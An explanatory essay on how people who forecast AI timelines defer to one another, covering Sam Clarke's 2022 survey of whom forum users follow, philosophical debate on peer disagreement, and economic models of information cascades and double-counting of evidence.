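# Deference and dissent in AI timeline forecasting

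## What a timeline forecast is and why copying matters

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing the work of the best human researchers. The forecast is a probability distribution over future years, which may include some probability of "never". In conversation, people usually quote only the median, the year by which they give the milestone an even chance of being reached. Timelines affect what people who worry about advanced AI choose to do, since someone who expects the decisive events within two years has little reason to follow a ten-year plan. Few of these people have studied the question themselves, and most take their numbers at least partly from somebody else, who may have done the same.

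Five groups produce and repeat most of these forecasts. Effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the gravest risks of the century. Readers of LessWrong, a website about reasoning, were arguing about superhuman AI long before ChatGPT. AI safety researchers in universities, non-profits and companies study how to keep advanced systems under control. Staff at laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work with models that the public has not seen. Professional forecasters come from outside the field, and the best known are "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Many people belong to two or three of these groups, and the groups read many of the same reports.

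### Two forecasts with one median

Ruth and Omar, two invented forecasters, both give the end of 2036 as their median for the same milestone. Ruth expects steady progress, so she puts 10% on arrival by the end of 2031 and 90% by the end of 2042. Omar thinks today's methods will either reach the milestone soon or stall for decades, so he puts 40% on arrival by the end of 2031 and only 65% by 2060. For a student starting a five-year doctorate at the end of 2026, the chance of finishing before the milestone is 90% on Ruth's view and 60% on Omar's.

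If 2031 passes without the milestone, each of them rules out the years that have gone and rescales the remaining probability. Ruth has 90% left, so her new median falls where her old distribution reached 55%, at about 2037. Omar has 60% left, so his new median falls where his old distribution reached 70%, sometime after 2060. Someone who had copied only "2036" from either of them would not have the distribution needed to make this update.

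Real forecasts can be just as lopsided. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes the probability distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, held in March 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this as "4 years" because almost everyone would take that to mean "between 3 and 5 years".

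The milestone matters as much as the spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six milestones that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including a particular capability, an effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people can agree about one milestone and disagree about the next. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt the step from there to AI that beats experts at everything, because progress in other fields may have to wait for data from outside AI research.

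As of early December 2026, published forecasts run from 2027 to 2050. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence is 2050. Part of the gap exists because the forecasts answer different questions. The Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that a commercial system outdoes a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 median also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. If one person held both numbers, that person's unconditional median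 would fall in the later 2050s. The panel also answered in April and May, half a year before Lifland and colleagues wrote.

### Deference and the forecast a person would give alone

Deference means moving one's forecast because of what someone else believes, without assessing that person's reasons. Suppose Ruth reached her 10% by the end of 2031 from her own reading. That figure is her independent impression, the forecast she would give from the arguments and evidence she has assessed, ignoring what others believe. She then learns that Omar, whom she considers better informed, says 40%, but she doesn't learn why. She gives his figure twice the weight of her own and arrives at 30%. This is her all-things-considered forecast, which also takes into account what other people believe. Deference accounts for the 20-point difference. Her median has not moved, because she and Omar both had 50% by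 the end of 2036. If she reports only the median, listeners can't tell that she deferred.

If Omar had explained his reasoning, and Ruth had checked it and found it good, the resulting change would have been part of her independent impression. An independent impression can include arguments learned from other people. A commenter on Sam Clarke's October 2022 post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, draws the same distinction, but it is harder to apply in practice. Another commenter observes that someone who hears technical reasons for "AI is N years away" may believe they are responding to the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. The speaker has usually chosen which reasons to pass on, and a listener who has never heard the counterarguments will have trouble noticing what was left out.

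In formal epistemology, as a third commenter recalls, deferring to someone can mean adopting their probability outright. People discussing timelines usually use the word more loosely, to cover any move towards another person's number, and Ruth defers in this looser sense.

Deferring is usually sensible for someone without time to study the question. Lifland and colleagues base their forecast on five simple models and one elaborate one, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors. An outsider would need weeks to find them. Even experienced readers struggle. Tadepalli spent eight hours reviewing a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and endorsed its conclusions, then publicly withdrew part of that endorsement within three weeks. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared their own medians with the update's, then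 took the comparison back after looking more closely and wrote, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". If people this familiar with the subject change their minds, a view that a newcomer forms over a weekend of reading deserves little weight against theirs.

Philosophers mostly agree about such lopsided cases. Croce writes in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that it is generally rational for a party with less evidence or fewer intellectual resources to align with the better-placed one, as a layperson should with a virologist on vaccine safety. Philosophers still dispute whether the layperson should adopt the expert's view entirely or only give it heavy weight.

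It is hard to tell who is better placed to forecast AI timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best general record, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey contains a small instance of the same error. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Eighteen months of short-range results are some evidence of who has been following the field, but much weaker evidence of who is right about a milestone that may be twenty years off, or about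 whether progress will stall before then.

### When equals disagree

Deciding whether to defer is easy when the other person is better informed. But many disagreements about timelines are between people who have read the same things and thought about them for about as long. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally well informed and equally likely to be right on the question.

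The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One of them does the math mentally and becomes highly confident that each share is $43. A friend does the same and becomes just as confident that it is $45. The two have done this many times before. They usually agree, and when they haven't, each has been right equally often. Tonight they are equally tired and have drunk the same amount of wine. How confident should the first diner now be in $43?

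Christensen argues for conciliation, which means moving one's belief towards that of a peer who disagrees. Here, the diners should treat $43 and $45 as roughly equally likely. Before doing the sum, both would have said that, if they came to disagree, either was as likely to have slipped. Both also knew that each would then have a convincing calculation in mind, so having one gives neither a new reason to favour their own answer. Christensen compares them to two people with identical, equally reliable watches, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Neither has reason to trust a watch more because they are wearing it. Similarly, a forecaster who puts rain at 55% should lower that estimate on learning that an equally accurate colleague, with the same data, says 45%. On the simplest version, the Equal Weight View, peers at 80% and 40% meet at 60%. Conciliation still allows people to dismiss some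 answers. If the friend announced $450, more than the whole bill, the first diner could reasonably stand by $43, because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, whoever does it.

The opposing view, steadfastness, is that one may keep one's belief when a peer disagrees. Some of its defenders argue that nobody can reason without relying on their own faculties, so when another person reaches what looks like the wrong answer, that is itself some sign that the other person has erred. Others point to insights that a person has but cannot put into words, which the peer therefore lacks. A further argument is that the two opinions cancel out and leave only the original evidence, so the diner who added correctly should keep their answer and the other should change theirs. Thomas Kelly once defended that argument, but in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*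 (2010) he took a middle position, that the right response depends on all the evidence, including both the bill and the disagreement. Steadfast philosophers also object that peers disagree about whether conciliation is correct, so by its own rule its supporters should become less sure of it. They add that a person who gave way to every peer would have few firm views left in politics or philosophy.

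Christensen's reply to the appeal to self-trust seems right for the restaurant, since the friend trusts her own faculties too. The argument from the original evidence is harder to dismiss, but it offers little guidance to a diner who cannot tell by introspection which of them added correctly. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Stewart Cohen notes that when beliefs are expressed as probabilities, complete steadfastness means not shifting by even one percentage point, which Cohen finds "extremely implausible". Few people who hold firm on AI timelines would claim that much, so their disagreement with conciliators is over how far to move.

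We also have no clear record of past timeline disputes to show who counts as a peer. Croce grants that exact peers are rare outside philosophers' examples, and suggests that when we can't judge a stranger's standing, we treat them much as we would a peer.

### From two diners to a community

The dinner example depends largely on both diners having done the sum. Suppose all four companions say $45. If each worked it out alone, the diner who got $43 should give way almost completely. If three of them just repeated the friend's answer, there are still only two calculations, and even odds remain about right. It is easy to ask who did the arithmetic at a dinner table, but not among people who quote AI timelines, and Clarke suspected that most of them had never worked out a forecast themselves. In that 2022 post Clarke worried that "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten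 people", and launched a survey to find out whom people were following.

Copying can do this damage even when everyone behaves sensibly. Imagine four equally well-informed colleagues whose independent impressions of the chance that some milestone arrives by the end of 2031 are 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. They compare notes and all settle on the average, 30%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The colleagues' average score improves from 0.525 to 0.49 if the milestone arrives in time, and from 0.125 to 0.09 if it does not. The gain is 0.035 either way, so a colleague who cannot tell whose impression is best has good reason to adopt the average.

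A newcomer who asks each of them hears 30% four times. Their first impressions ranged from 10% to 60%, but to the newcomer the answers sound like four independent estimates that closely agree. The newcomer doesn't know that one colleague had reasons to think the milestone was near and another had reasons to think it was far off, and so can't ask either of them why. The four still remember their first numbers, but if they state and act on only the 30%, nobody has much incentive to check whose reasons were sound.

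## Whom people said they deferred to

In October 2022 Sam Clarke, then at the AI governance research group GovAI, tried to identify who had worked out the timelines that others were repeating. Clarke guessed, as an illustration, that ten people had done so. The guess was based on everyday experience that people who quoted timelines didn't often explain how they had arrived at them.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke expected several harms if the guess was right. People would be too confident in their forecasts because they would think they had more evidence than they did. The community might hear the same views repeatedly and decide that it had largely settled the question. Groups of people who mostly talked to each other would converge on similar forecasts for no good reason, although Clarke granted that having different groups work on different assumptions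 can help. And people who never had to describe how they deferred would not have to check whether their method made sense.

The overconfidence could be large. One commenter on the post cited a rule that people who have no evidence of their own yet should multiply their odds by the other person's odds. Suppose a newcomer starts at even odds that some milestone arrives by 2040, then hears ten people say 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. If the ten drew on separate evidence, the newcomer should multiply by 3/2 ten times and reach about 98%. If nine of them were repeating the tenth, the newcomer should multiply only once and reach 60%.

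In 2018, more than a dozen people told another commenter that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. Their reason was that smart people they trusted were saying so, and a couple of them traced the prediction to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions were worth roughly one well-informed opinion, and the prediction came true about a year later.

### The survey

Clarke then ran a survey, at Daniel Kokotajlo's suggestion, that took about half a minute and was open to anyone. Ninety-one users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, answered. Clarke asked them which sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). They could also name themselves, meaning their own independent impression.

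Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy who had written Bio Anchors, a long forecast of transformative AI, in 2020. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. The next most common were Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Christiano had left OpenAI and ran an AI alignment non-profit, Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list.

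These are ratios between small numbers. If each respondent named a source only once, each person in the group of four had at most 45 mentions, and everyone below them had at most about 22. Replacing a few respondents could have changed the order within the group.

This count treats a first choice and a third choice alike. Clarke also tried a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The two methods can rank people differently. If ten respondents put Ruth first and fifteen put Omar third, Omar wins the simple count by 15 to 10, and Ruth wins the weighted one by 30 to 15. Weighting the real data changed the order slightly, but the same two answers stayed on top and the same four people came next. Clarke chose the points, though, and respondents never said how much weight they gave anyone. Someone who deferred almost completely to Cotra and someone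 who deferred equally to three people would have filled in the form the same way.

### Counting related sources together

Three people named by one respondent may not represent three separate opinions, because they may have worked from the same material, so Clarke and a colleague also counted the answers in groups. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report into an Open Philanthropy group, and Yudkowsky and MIRI into another. Kokotajlo and respondents' own views each had a separate category, and everything else went into a fifth. McCaffary writes in *AI timelines deference*, the notes to the analysis code, that the answers were grouped because some people had written a report together or had repeatedly expressed similar views in public.

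The Open Philanthropy group did have close ties. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about Cotra's Bio Anchors report, Christiano helped Cotra with the report and Karnofsky wrote an article summarising it. A respondent who named all three was therefore largely deferring to one body of analysis. Their forecasts differed, however. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared published forecasts at around the time of the survey. Cotra's personal median was 2040, the median in Bio Anchors was 2052, and Karnofsky's was about 2060, so people who deferred to this group could have ended up with medians twenty years apart.

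Giving Kokotajlo a separate category may overstate how separate those forecasts were. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), someone recalls a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and credited Cotra's work as the foundation. A reply that appears to come from Kokotajlo agrees. In a later discussion, *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo's median for when AI could do 99% of today's fully remote jobs was 4 years away and Cotra's was 13. Kokotajlo had used much of Cotra's framework with different assumptions and reached a different answer. By the definitions in the last section, that is an independent impression that includes someone else's arguments, though the two forecasts could still share any mistakes in the framework.

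Deferring to Yudkowsky is harder to interpret, because Yudkowsky has published few numbers. Astral Codex Ten could point only to an even-odds bet on 2030, which Yudkowsky did not offer entirely seriously. Respondents who named Yudkowsky may have adopted the view that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra thought, without having a specific date to copy.

### How far to trust the answers

Clarke acknowledged that the 91 volunteers probably don't represent the users of the two forums, let alone everyone who acts on a timeline. The post announcing the survey may also have favoured Cotra. It urged readers to be open about their sources and offered model sentences, including one in which the speaker simply defers to Cotra and another in which the speaker puts their own numbers into Bio Anchors. Anyone who read these before filling in the form had just seen Cotra's name.

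The answers I trust least are those in which people named themselves. Clarke had expected fewer of them, and suspected that people with their own views were keener to respond because having them is "cool". A commenter, jtm, thought this could distort even anonymous answers, since people avoid admitting to themselves that they have no view. One respondent later wondered whether they had claimed an independent view when they only had confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and intuitions absorbed from the people around them. The form gave no rule for how much effort turns someone else's argument into one's own impression, so two people who had spent the same afternoon reading Bio Anchors could have answered differently, one "Cotra" and the other "myself".

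Clarke was also surprised by how many different names people gave, but suspected that some of the less popular ones were people who themselves deferred to someone else. If a respondent names a friend who defers to Cotra, for example, the survey counts the friend as a separate source, so the counts may understate deference. Clarke also concluded that someone who talked to lots of people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than expected.

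The survey could not capture "anti-deference", which a commenter on Clarke's announcement described as rejecting a view because of who holds it. If a well-known sceptic such as Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to general intelligence, some listeners may become more confident that it will. Marcus's view has influenced their forecasts, but they would be unlikely to list him as a source.

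The form also had no question about how much deferring had changed anyone's forecast. One commenter proposed asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, asking again, and comparing the change with the odds rule above. That would measure how much a particular person influences others' forecasts, which a ranking of three names can't do.

The survey is good evidence that a few sources had most of the influence on the people who answered, but much weaker evidence of a deference cascade. In a cascade, people adopt, one after another, the visible opinion of those before them, and their own information never reaches the group. The counts would look the same if dozens of respondents had each compared the available forecasts, decided that Cotra had done the most thorough work, and named Cotra without knowing that others would. Clarke asked only for names. To tell these cases apart,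 one would also need to know when people adopted their numbers, whose numbers they had already heard, and what they would have said otherwise.

### Epoch's staff chose differently

Another commenter on the results, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that Epoch's team had different favourites. For Epoch's review, eight staff members rated how much they trusted several published forecasts, treating those based on explicit models separately from those based on overall judgement. Among the judgement-based forecasts, they gave most weight to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records on prediction platforms and in contests, followed by Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Cotra's personal forecast came third, ahead of Karnofsky's and a 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers by the organisation AI Impacts.

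| Judgement-based forecast | Median year | Average weight | Range across the eight staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 |

The eight disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Five gave the most weight to Samotsvety, two to Cotra and one to Metaculus.

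Grilo's comparison is informative but uneven, because Epoch's review included both Cotra's Bio Anchors model and Cotra's personal forecast. Bio Anchors received an average weight of 0.50, almost twice that of any other explicit model, and the staff who trusted it tended to give Cotra's personal forecast more weight too. The staff chose from a fixed list that left out Christiano, Yudkowsky and the staff themselves. The review also omitted Kokotajlo, who had explained his forecast in less detail. Epoch warns that the weights do not necessarily reflect the staff's all-things-considered timelines.

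Clarke was pleased that forum users had given Metaculus little weight and had mostly passed over the surveys of AI researchers. Clarke argued that many respondents to those surveys give inconsistent views, and that there isn't much reason to expect AI researchers to be good at forecasting.

In these figures the medians of the three favourites fall within four years of each other, so the choice among them hardly matters to someone who wants only a median. The gap was wider at the time of the survey, before Epoch replaced its Samotsvety figures with the team's newer forecast, in which AI arrives significantly sooner than in the one from September 2022. The three medians may be close because three separate efforts reached the same answer, or because they drew on the same work. Epoch notes that judgement-based forecasts may use the explicit models as inputs. If Samotsvety's forecasters had read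 Bio Anchors and given it some credence, a person who chose Samotsvety over Cotra was still partly relying on Cotra.

### Evidence since 2022

Nobody appears to have repeated the October 2022 survey, so the best direct evidence of whom people follow on AI timelines is four years old. The names have very likely changed, because the survey predates Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario and METR's published measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

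The closest later evidence comes from McLean (2024), *Big Picture AI Safety*, which interviewed 17 AI safety experts, including Cotra, between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked each what mistakes the field had made. Four said that many of its members don't think enough for themselves, and that some too readily adopt the views of a small elite such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, thought that lots of people were probably "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If so, any survey that asks people whom they defer to will undercount deference.

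Four of the 17 interviewees raised the problem, but that doesn't show how common it is. The interviews did not all cover the same topics, so the 13 who didn't mention it did not necessarily disagree. The interviewees were also talking about the field's views in general, and described other people's habits more than their own.

A forecaster who commented on Ord's essay in 2026 reported usually giving probabilities close to an independent view to avoid deference cascades. The forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and expected that deferring to others would lengthen that median slightly.

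The most heated recent argument is about the years before the survey. In 2025 Yudkowsky claimed that, as late as 2020, Open Philanthropy's position on timelines had centred on Cotra's estimate of about 30 years, and that this belief had in effect controlled its funding. Former insiders and grantees disputed much of the funding claim. One of them, who had worked at an AI safety research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a 30-year median was a fair, if crude, summary of the organisation's view in about 2020. This commenter recalled asking an Open Philanthropy staff member for their opinion and getting no answer, because the staff member didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. The commenter also thought that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, mainly because they regarded its staff as good thinkers, and that the LessWrong community had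 deferred just as heavily to Yudkowsky. In the commenter's experience, both sides underestimated how much they deferred.

Some influential people kept their forecasts private at the time. Another commenter described a confidential 2018 talk whose hosts worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience not to repeat this, fearing it would draw others into building AI without making them any more careful. Outsiders couldn't defer to forecasts they never heard, so the names in Clarke's survey reflect who was willing to publish as well as who was persuasive.

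A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Yudkowsky's post gave evidence that at least one group had formed its own timelines before Cotra's Bio Anchors report existed. In 2017 the commenter had asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to draw their probability distributions for artificial general intelligence without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Cotra's report came out three years later with a median of 2052, well after six of these eight.

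Even so, the eight worked at one institute and knew something of each other's thinking. According to another commenter, a couple of leading AI safety researchers had spent that year arguing for five-year timelines. Five of the eight medians fall between 2032 and 2035. Colleagues who had heard and discussed the same arguments could have agreed that closely without copying each other that day.

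## How a deference cascade forms

Colleagues who discuss a question for years may reach similar forecasts without copying one another, but copying produces the same agreement much faster. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, described how people who reason flawlessly and care only about being right can still ignore their own evidence to follow a few early choices. Banerjee (1992) independently reached the same idea in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. A deference cascade is the same process, with people following early opinions instead of early choices.

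### Answering in turn

In the model, people choose between two options one after another. Each has a private piece of evidence, which economists call a signal, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. For example, suppose the question is whether some AI milestone will arrive by the end of 2035, and each person may answer only yes or no. Before anyone looks into it, the two answers are equally likely. Each person then does their own reading, which points to the correct answer 70% of the time. Whether one person's reading is misleading doesn't affect whether another's is.

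Ann answers first. She has only her own reading, so she goes with it, and everyone can tell which way it pointed.

Bob answers next. If his reading matches Ann's answer, he gives the same answer. If it differs, the two pieces of evidence are equally strong and cancel out, so he tosses a coin.

Carol hears both answers. If they differ, Ann's and Bob's readings pointed in opposite directions and cancel out, so she follows her own. If both said yes, Ann's reading certainly pointed to yes and Bob's probably did, though his may have pointed to no and he chose yes by tossing a coin. In that case, before considering her own reading, Carol should put the chance that yes is correct at 75%. If her reading points to no, that chance drops only to 57%, so she still does best to say yes. She will therefore say yes whatever her reading, which starts a cascade.

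Dan can work this out, so he learns nothing from Carol's answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he also says yes, as does everyone after him.

How often this goes wrong depends on the four ways in which Ann's and Bob's readings can fall.

| Ann's reading | Bob's reading | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Both answer correctly |
| Right | Wrong | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | Bob tosses a coin: 0.105 both correct, 0.105 split |
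| Wrong | Right | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | Bob tosses a coin: 0.105 both wrong, 0.105 split |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Both answer wrongly |

Ann and Bob therefore start a correct cascade with probability 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195. The probability that they split and no cascade begins is 0.21.

After a split, Carol and Dan face the same odds that Ann and Bob did, and so does each later pair. The chance of getting through ten people without a cascade is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 2,450, so a cascade almost always starts early. The chance that the cascade is correct is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. If each reading is right with probability p, that chance is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

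About 25% of groups therefore settle on the wrong answer. One person relying only on their own reading would be wrong 30% of the time, so hearing the others helps very little. If 100 people each did their reading and voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong fewer than twice in 100,000 votes. People who answer in turn have the same 100 readings between them, but nearly all of that evidence stays private. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that, however accurate the readings are, answering in turn captures less than half of the improvement that pooling them would bring. With weak readings it captures almost none. If each reading is right 55% of the time, the group is right about 57% of the time.

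In Banerjee's example, a hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants. Before anyone gets a signal, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people get signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, which leaves the slight initial lean towards A, so she goes there too. She would have done so with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice, and all 100 eat at A. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third and everyone after would have chosen B. Joining the first diner was the better bet for her, but it left the people after her worse off.

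An expert who speaks early can make matters worse. Suppose Ann's reading is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Bob and everyone after him then do best to repeat Ann's answer, even when their own readings disagree. The group is wrong whenever Ann is, which is 29% of the time instead of 25%. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority. Newcomers to AI timelines usually hear what the best-known forecasters think before they have a number of their own.

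### Why cascades break easily

Nobody in a cascade has much reason to be confident. If 1,000 people in a row have said yes, an observer who understands the process still gives yes only a 75% chance, because only Ann's and Bob's answers carried any information. A little public evidence is therefore enough to break the cascade. Suppose everyone sees a new result that points to no, and such results are right 65% of the time, less often than one person's reading. The next person then starts at 62% instead of 75%. She says no if her own reading also points to no, which lowers her estimate to 41%, and yes if it points to yes. Her answer again depends on her own evidence, so the people after her can learn from it.

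Repeated public evidence can correct most of the errors. Bikhchandani and colleagues modeled a case where 1,000 people choose in turn and signals are right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the group ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal, as reliable as a private one, raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

The mere possibility that the better option has changed can break a cascade. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues suppose that after 100 people have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the better option has switched. The next person goes back to following their own signal, and the group ends up reversing its choice more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the better option switches.

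Unlike a cascade, which is fragile, conformity that comes from social pressure gets harder to break with each person who joins. If many people's forecasts jump after a single new benchmark result, that fits a fragile cascade, but it isn't enough to show that the community's timelines were one. People who had each thought carefully about the question would also move together after reading the same result.

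### Cascades in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published a test of the model in 1997, with students in groups of six. In the main version, one urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. A die roll that the students didn't see determined which urn the group would use. Each student in turn drew one ball in private, put it back, and guessed the urn aloud. A single draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. A correct guess earned $2, so students had no financial reason to agree with one another.

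Anderson and Holt looked at the 56 rounds in which the early guesses were lopsided enough that a student should ignore a contrary draw. Cascades formed in 41 of them (73%), sometimes on the wrong urn. In the other 15, someone departed from the pattern. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment, also tried rules that rewarded people for agreeing with the group, and again observed substantial cascades.

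The experiment is good evidence that people will disregard their own evidence when a few others agree on a different answer, even if nobody rewards them for conforming. But the students knew exactly how reliable each draw was, and they could announce only a guess. Forecasters know much less about the quality of other people's evidence, but they can share much more of their own.

### Why stated probabilities should prevent a pure cascade

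Suppose people can state probabilities instead of answering yes or no, and Ann says 70%. If Bob's reading agrees with hers, the combined odds are 49 to 9 and he says 84%. If it disagrees, he says 50%. Carol can tell from Bob's number which way his reading pointed, and she can add her own evidence. Everyone after her can do the same, so no evidence is lost and the group's forecast keeps getting closer to the truth. The 2021 survey gives the general result that cascades don't occur when even a small difference in someone's evidence changes what they do. Forecasters can also explain their reasons, which should let Carol assess Ann's and Bob's evidence directly. A pure cascade should not arise among people who state careful probabilities and explain them.

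Rounding can bring the cascade back. Suppose people may say only 0%, 50% or 100%, and each wants the lowest Brier score. After her reading, Ann believes the probability is either 70% or 30%. Rounding to the nearer extreme gives her an expected score of 0.3, while saying 50% guarantees 0.25. She says 50% in either case, so Bob learns nothing from her and says 50% too, and the group never learns anything. If Ann had been limited to 0% or 100%, Bob would at least have learned which way her reading pointed.

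Talk about timelines can be nearly this coarse. Someone who says only that they have "short timelines" has reduced a probability distribution to one of about three values. Actions reveal even less. A student who sees three friends leave their doctorates to work on AI safety has seen three yes-or-no choices, as in the original model. The student may not know whether the second and third friends left because the first did.

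### Counting the same evidence more than once

Precise probabilities protect the group only if Carol realises that Bob's 84% already includes Ann's evidence. If she treats the two numbers as separate findings, she counts Ann's evidence twice. Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied people who make this mistake by treating each earlier forecast as if it reflected only the forecaster's own evidence.

In the example below, Ann's and Bob's readings point to yes, and the next three people's readings point to no. Each person multiplies the odds from their own reading by the odds from every forecast they have heard, as if the forecasts were independent.

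| Forecaster | Own reading | Forecast that the answer is yes | What all the readings so far support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| Bob | Yes | 84% | 84% |
| Carol | No | 84% | 70% |
| Dan | No | 97% | 50% |
| Eve | No | 99.9% | 30% |

Dan counts Ann's reading four times, once from Ann, once from Bob and twice from Carol. Eve counts it eight times, and the number doubles with each further person. Three of the five readings point to no, yet Eve is almost certain of yes. If Ann's reading had been the only one pointing to yes, everyone after her would have said 50%, however long the line.

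Double-counting can be worse than an ordinary cascade. People who understand a cascade know that the agreement around them is weak evidence, so in the earlier example they are only 75% sure, while people who double-count become completely sure, sometimes of the wrong answer. In simulations of their main example, Eyster and Rabin found that people became sure of the wrong answer 11% of the time, even though everyone stated their exact belief. They also considered three people who take turns forever and receive fresh evidence each time. Each would eventually find the truth alone, but by listening to one another they can all become certain of something false. Forecasters who revise their timelines every few months are closer to this case than to a line of people who each speak once. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in the proof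 that such forecasts always run to certainty, and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

The mistake is easy to make because, to avoid it, Dan would have to know whom Carol and Bob had listened to and how much weight they had given each person. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect people to fully discount the repetition when all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, stock or drug.

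DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. In their model, a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy, so a widely quoted forecaster can sway a community more than a better-informed one who talks to few people. The model also predicts that people's opinions on many separate issues will come to line up along a single spectrum. If that happens among people who follow AI, someone's timeline would become a good guide to their views on issues with little logical connection to it.

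People can avoid double counting, at least under easy conditions. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) ran a four-day game with 789 students at a US university. The students answered three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. Each student received a suggested answer to every question. They knew that it could be wrong but that most players had the right one, so talking to others could help. The suggestions were right 55% of the time, and the students' final guesses were right 61.3% of the time.

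If the students had been double counting, a suggestion should have influenced someone more when it reached them through several people. Extra routes made no difference for suggestions that came directly from the person who had originally received them. They did increase the influence of second-hand suggestions, but second-hand information often got lost on the way, and extra routes made it more likely to arrive. Once Mobius and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate of double counting was close to zero. They think the students probably passed on the source's name with each suggestion, a practice they call tagging.

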